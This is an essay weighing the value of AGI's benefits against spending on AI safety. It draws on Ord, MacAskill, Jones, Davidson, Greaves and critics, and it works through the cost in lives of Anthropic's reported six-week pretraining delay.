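A bednet saves a child who would probably have died without it. AGI's contribution is harder to isolate, because people would go on inventing things with the AI they already have, and what they would achieve that way isn't a benefit of AGI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy even if companies built nothing stronger. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar point, adding that the full gains would take more data centres, but neither article estimates how large those gains would be.

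AGI could add value by bringing good things forward, by making humanity more likely to survive, or by making the future better if it does. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare these contributions by plotting the value of humanity's existence over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Faster progress shifts the curve to the left, survival makes it longer, and better values or institutions make it higher.

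### Getting there sooner

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research group Forethought, Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, wealth and morals a year ahead of where they would have been. He shows that whether this would be good depends on what eventually ends humanity, even though it seems obviously good because life keeps improving.

Suppose this year is worth 100 units, the last year of human history will be worth 300, and a burst of progress moves humanity ahead by one year. If an asteroid or the death of the Sun ends humanity on a fixed date, people skip a year worth 100 and get an extra year worth 300 at the end, a gain of 200. If humanity instead ends because it invents something lethal, the burst also brings that invention a year closer, so people skip the year worth 100 and get no extra year at the end. Ord compares this second case to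 skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. If e is the probability that the end moves with progress, the expected gain from a one-year advance is

(1 − e) × value of the final year − value of this year

With the numbers above, the advance is worthwhile if e is below 67 percent. Under Jones's ceiling on utility, even infinite wealth raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so e has to be below 14 percent. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker when life has less room to improve.

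This argument is about humanity as a whole, but someone who would die of cancer next year gains a great deal from an early cure, whatever happens in the long run. If we count only people alive now, speed can therefore be AGI's main benefit. On the total view, which also counts everyone who will live later, getting AGI a year sooner or later hardly matters with a billion years ahead.

Faster progress might also make the future longer. Jones reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest it may be best to speed up growth to get through a dangerous period more quickly. This helps if each year in that period carries a risk. If nuclear war has a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, for example, reaching safety ten years sooner avoids a risk of about 1 percent. It doesn't help if the danger comes from new inventions, because people then face the same inventions with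 less time to prepare for each. Ord leans towards the view that the danger comes from new inventions. He says that progress can't reduce extinction risk much by protecting us from nature, because the natural risk is already small, and that progress itself seems to be adding larger risks.

However, AGI would not advance everything equally, and might speed up chemistry much more than diplomacy. Ord calls such uneven advances differential progress. He warns that the argument for them can be uncomfortable for enthusiasts, because if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some things would be good, advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. He thinks this could favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science and technology.

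### Surviving into a mediocre future

Aligned AGI could also protect humanity from other dangers, though the value of that protection depends on how long it lasts. Survival alone may not be enough, either. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a small fraction of what they could have had.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill puts S at roughly 80 percent or more and F at roughly 10 percent or less. If S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, eliminating all risk of such a loss would add 2 percent of the best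 future's value (20 percent × 10 percent), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent × 90 percent).

The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's values, and the last two show what happens when F is higher.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
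| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

Flourishing offers the larger gain when F is lower than S. The low values of F come from an unusually demanding standard. MacAskill thinks a world like ours without its worst flaws, and with plenty of what people now want, might be much closer in value to the present world than to the best possible one. A reader who thinks health, freedom and plenty are most of what matters would put F near the value in the bottom row and would therefore see survival as the bigger problem.

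Aligning AGI mostly helps with survival, and the users of an aligned system may still want something mediocre or cruel. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as a willingness to accept correction, and deciding carefully who owns space and what rights digital minds have.

MacAskill admits that nobody knows how much work on flourishing can achieve, and considers this the best argument against his view. At a ratio of 36, a dollar spent on flourishing could do as much good as a dollar spent on survival while solving a 36 times smaller share of its problem. That margin is large, but it doesn't help if the money solves nothing. He also argues that survival work is worth less than the formula implies, because a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average.

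### Counting each invention once

Crediting AGI with the full benefit of every drug, battery and reactor it helps to invent can easily lead to counting the same benefit several times. For example, suppose an AI designs a cancer drug, a group of hospitals tests it and a factory makes it, and the drug saves 100,000 lives. If any of the three had been missing, the drug would have saved nobody. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of 100,000 lives, and adding these values gives 300,000 lives, three times the number saved.

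Canals and railways had the opposite problem, since their separate values added up to less than the value of having both. Adding up counterfactual values therefore doesn't give a reliable total. A fair total counts the drug once and then divides the credit. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) gives research only 40 percent of the credit for productivity growth and the rest to things like start-ups, investment and learning on the job.

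Double counting also distorts comparisons between AGI and a particular rival technology. Suppose existing research would deliver fusion power in 2060, extra funding could deliver it in 2050, and AGI would deliver it in 2040. AGI alone would bring fusion forward by 20 years, and the extra funding alone would bring it forward by 10. But if AGI delivers fusion in 2040, the extra funding doesn't make it arrive any sooner.

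The prospect of AGI lowers the value of some projects, particularly slow research that AI would soon overtake, and raises the value of things AI would need, such as faster clinical trials. It doesn't make bednets less valuable, because a child saved from malaria in 2027 may live to benefit from whatever AGI invents.

### What safety is worth to people now alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

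1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the risk will arrive sometime in the next 10 to 20 years, removing it could be worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His calculation gives no weight to future generations.

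The $100,000 is the value of eliminating the whole risk, but nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce it. For his baseline, Jones guesses that the risk starts at 1 percent, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The optimal spending in his model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the optimum averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

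The baseline recommendation conflicts with the rule it started from. Under that rule, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 per person. GDP is $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to count the cost of one year's spending instead of ten. Correcting this reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero. But the baseline's 1 percent risk is low compared with the median answer of AI researchers in a survey Jones cites, which was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is still about 8 percent of GDP a year.

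Jones's more modest proposal doesn't depend on the model. In slides from February 2026, he calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP on safety, or about $100 billion. To be worth that much at $10 million per life, the spending must save 10,000 Americans in expectation, which means cutting the average American's risk of death by about 0.003 percentage points. At the effectiveness in his baseline, it would cut the risk by only 0.001 points. By the estimate Tarsney cites, it would cut the risk by one point. Because these estimates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, the first few billion dollars might be best spent on finding out what works.

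Jones told his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that the right amount is far larger than current spending. That is plausible for a government that would otherwise pay up to $10 million to save a life, but it doesn't follow for a donor who can save one for a few thousand dollars. By Jones's rule, reducing Americans' risk by one percentage point would be worth about $34 trillion to them. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a much lower limit for donors. It estimates that cutting existential risk by one point saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's recommended charities only if it costs less than $234 billion.

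### Bednets, pandemics and research

Counting future people can reverse that comparison. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good a dollar can do in the near future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper estimates that the best near-term programmes save 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $250 billion on strengthening healthcare would cut the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. If 10<sup>24</sup> people would otherwise live in the future, this saves around 200 million lives per $100 in expectation.

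The table repeats the calculation for other population sizes. The AI column uses Greaves and MacAskill's earlier figure, that spending $1 billion gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

| People counted | Pandemic prevention, lives per $100 | AI safety, lives per $100 | Bednets, lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion now alive | 0.0000015 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, if people stay on Earth | 0.018 | 100 | 0.025 |
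| 10<sup>24</sup> | 180 million | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.025 |

If people stay on Earth, pandemic prevention is slightly worse than bednets. Almost all of its advantage in the last row comes from people who would live in space or in computers. The case for AI safety depends much less on the size of the future, but only because the 1 in 100,000 figure is so much more optimistic than the pandemic figure. No trial or historical record supports that 1 in 100,000. The bednet figure is based on far better evidence, although it leaves out the descendants of the children who survive.

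*Paper summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the advantage shrinks on a person-affecting view and disappears if the long-run future would be bad on balance. Some similar estimates rest on little more than assumption. *Against Longtermism*, a critic's blog post, quotes one in which a $10,000 donation towards preventing a repressive world government saves 100 lives. That result depends on two unmeasured figures, a 0.1 percent improvement in the average future life and a 0.1 percent chance that the improvement lasts.

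These figures are also for the next $100 spent, and the hundred-billionth dollar may achieve far less. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and do not show that society should invest far more in the distant future than it does now.

Research funding is another possible use of the money. Davidson's estimate, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), begins with a deliberately simple example. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research, and productivity grows by 1 percent a year. An extra $20 billion raises spending by 1 percent, so growth that year is 1.01 percent and everyone is 0.01 percent richer afterwards. Over 50 years, for 8 billion people, this is worth as much as making 400 million people 10 percent richer for one year. Giving $50 each to 400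 million people who live on $500 a year would have the same benefit and also cost $20 billion.

He then corrects his simple estimate of the value of research. He lowers it because research accounts for only part of growth, ideas become harder to find, and some poor countries may not benefit from inventions made for rich ones, but raises it because better technology also gives workers more machines. Together, the corrections reduce the value to 45 percent of the simple estimate.

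| Use of $1 | Benefit, compared with $1 for someone on $50,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Average research project | 45 |
| Cash for someone on $500 a year | 100 |
| Open Philanthropy's minimum for health grants in 2022 | 1,000 |

This is compatible with the high return that Jones and Summers found, because they measured benefits in dollars, and most of those benefits go to people who are already well off. Davidson expects the best research projects to do much better than the average one, and thinks that campaigning for more skilled immigration could do more good than funding research directly.

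Davidson's estimate assumes that research will work as it has in the past. If research today brought advanced AI closer, and AI then accelerated all other research, the return could be much higher. Davidson reports that in this case the funder sees a stronger reason to reduce AI's risks than to speed up its development. The distinction between total and marginal value supports this view, because companies already pay to make AI more capable so they can sell the result, and a donor's extra million would hardly speed that up. Companies have less reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits everyone else.

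### Can anyone foresee the net effect?

An action's intended effects may be a tiny part of what it causes. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Because even small acts can change who is later born, Lenman thinks we have little idea which of our acts have the best consequences.

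Greaves answers part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant to result from sparing the woman than from killing her. Possibilities this evenly matched cancel out, so he can decide by the effects he can foresee. The choice is harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Bednets save children, but they also affect population, incomes and politics for generations, and those effects could be good or bad.

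The value of AI safety work is also hard to estimate. A better way to make AI follow instructions makes it less dangerous, but also more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. If a grant has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is less than a fifth of what its supporters would calculate if they ignored the chance of harm. A donor who can't tell whether the chance of lowering the risk is 55 percent or 45 percent doesn't know whether to make the grant.

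Defenders of AI safety reply that the obscurity of its distant effects is no reason to prefer bednets, whose distant effects are just as obscure. That is true for someone who gives the distant future full weight. But if the obscure effects roughly cancel out, the decision depends on the effects people can predict, and bednets have a clear advantage in those. Discounting at 3 percent a year leads to a similar result, because most of the unforeseeable effects come late and so count for less. A donor can also favour work that looks useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, such as better security against the theft of dangerous models.

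### Present needs

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust this comparison. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they say grew out of eugenics. They argue that the promise of a future utopia lets companies excuse the harm they do now, for example to badly paid workers who label data, and draws resources away from people who need them. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which others can test for safety, because they think nobody can properly test a system like AGI that is supposed to do everything.

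Where an idea comes from doesn't show whether it is true, and Jones's case for spending on safety counts only people now alive. Much of the money probably wouldn't have helped the poor otherwise, since an investor who didn't buy shares in an AI company would probably buy shares in something else. Scientists, electricity and political attention are scarcer than money, and AI does take them from other uses. Charitable donations to AI safety directly displace other giving, since every $4,000 could have saved a child instead.

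Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about the promises themselves. Promising a cure for cancer costs a company nothing, and its shares rise as more people believe the promise. Bostrom, who takes AGI far more seriously, also gives some support to their preference for narrower systems. Rodriguez's point about today's models implies that a slower race needn't mean fewer benefits in the next few years.

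### The six-week delay

Amodei has made this kind of trade-off in practice. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but argued that companies should slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that developers can change the chance that AI leads to disaster. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

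About 170,000 people die every day, or 7.1 million in six weeks. If AI could have prevented all those deaths, and a six-week delay postponed its benefits by the full six weeks, 0.09 percent of the 8 billion people now alive would die as a result. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.09 percentage points. On Bostrom's reasoning from 2003, if the future lasts a billion years, the delay loses only six weeks of it, so cutting the risk by about one in ten billion is enough.

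The benefits might slip by less than the assumed six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

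A rule that sounds milder could cause a longer delay. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent evidence. The table shows how much each delay would have to cut the risk if it postponed the benefits by the same amount.

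| Measure | Benefits slip by | Cut needed if AI prevents all deaths | If AI prevents a quarter | On Bostrom's 2003 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, as modelled | 3 days | 0.006 points | 0.002 points | 1 in 120 billion |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.08 points | 0.02 points | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six-week delay, in full | 42 days | 0.09 points | 0.02 points | 1 in 9 billion |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.27 points | 0.07 points | 1 in 3 billion |

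The second assumption, that AI could prevent every death, is far too generous for the near future. The 170,000 include people who die in wars and car crashes, and children who die of diseases that doctors can already treat cheaply. New drugs also have to go through trials, and if the trials determine how soon drugs become available, a later model may not delay the drugs much. The 0.09 points would stay the same if AI let people live for 1,400 years, because the victims of a catastrophe would lose those extra years too. But if AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, the mostly old people who died during the delay would lose fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe, so a smaller cut in the risk would be enough to justify the delay.

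Whether six weeks is enough to cut the risk by 0.09 points depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, as in one of Bostrom's timing examples, it falls by 0.24 points in six weeks. If it starts at 5 percent and falls at the same rate, it drops by only 0.06 points. Anthropic is also using the time to move staff to safety and related work. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who were improving the models' capabilities have already moved, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Their work could reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later than it otherwise would.

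Both the harm and the benefit of a delay depend on what other companies do. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's rivals carry on, patients may get the same treatments from another company's model, in which case the delay would cause few deaths. But it would also do little to reduce the risk from those rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if a careful company builds the technology first and 60 percent if another one does. With those numbers, if a delay made a careless company one percentage point more likely to build it first, the total risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points, more than twice the reduction the delay needed to achieve.

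Amodei hopes instead that competitors will copy responsible practices because customers and recruits reward them. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. A six-week delay that made such an agreement even slightly more likely could matter more than anything Anthropic's engineers do in those six weeks.

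Another commenter wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay causes almost no additional deaths and does little to improve safety.
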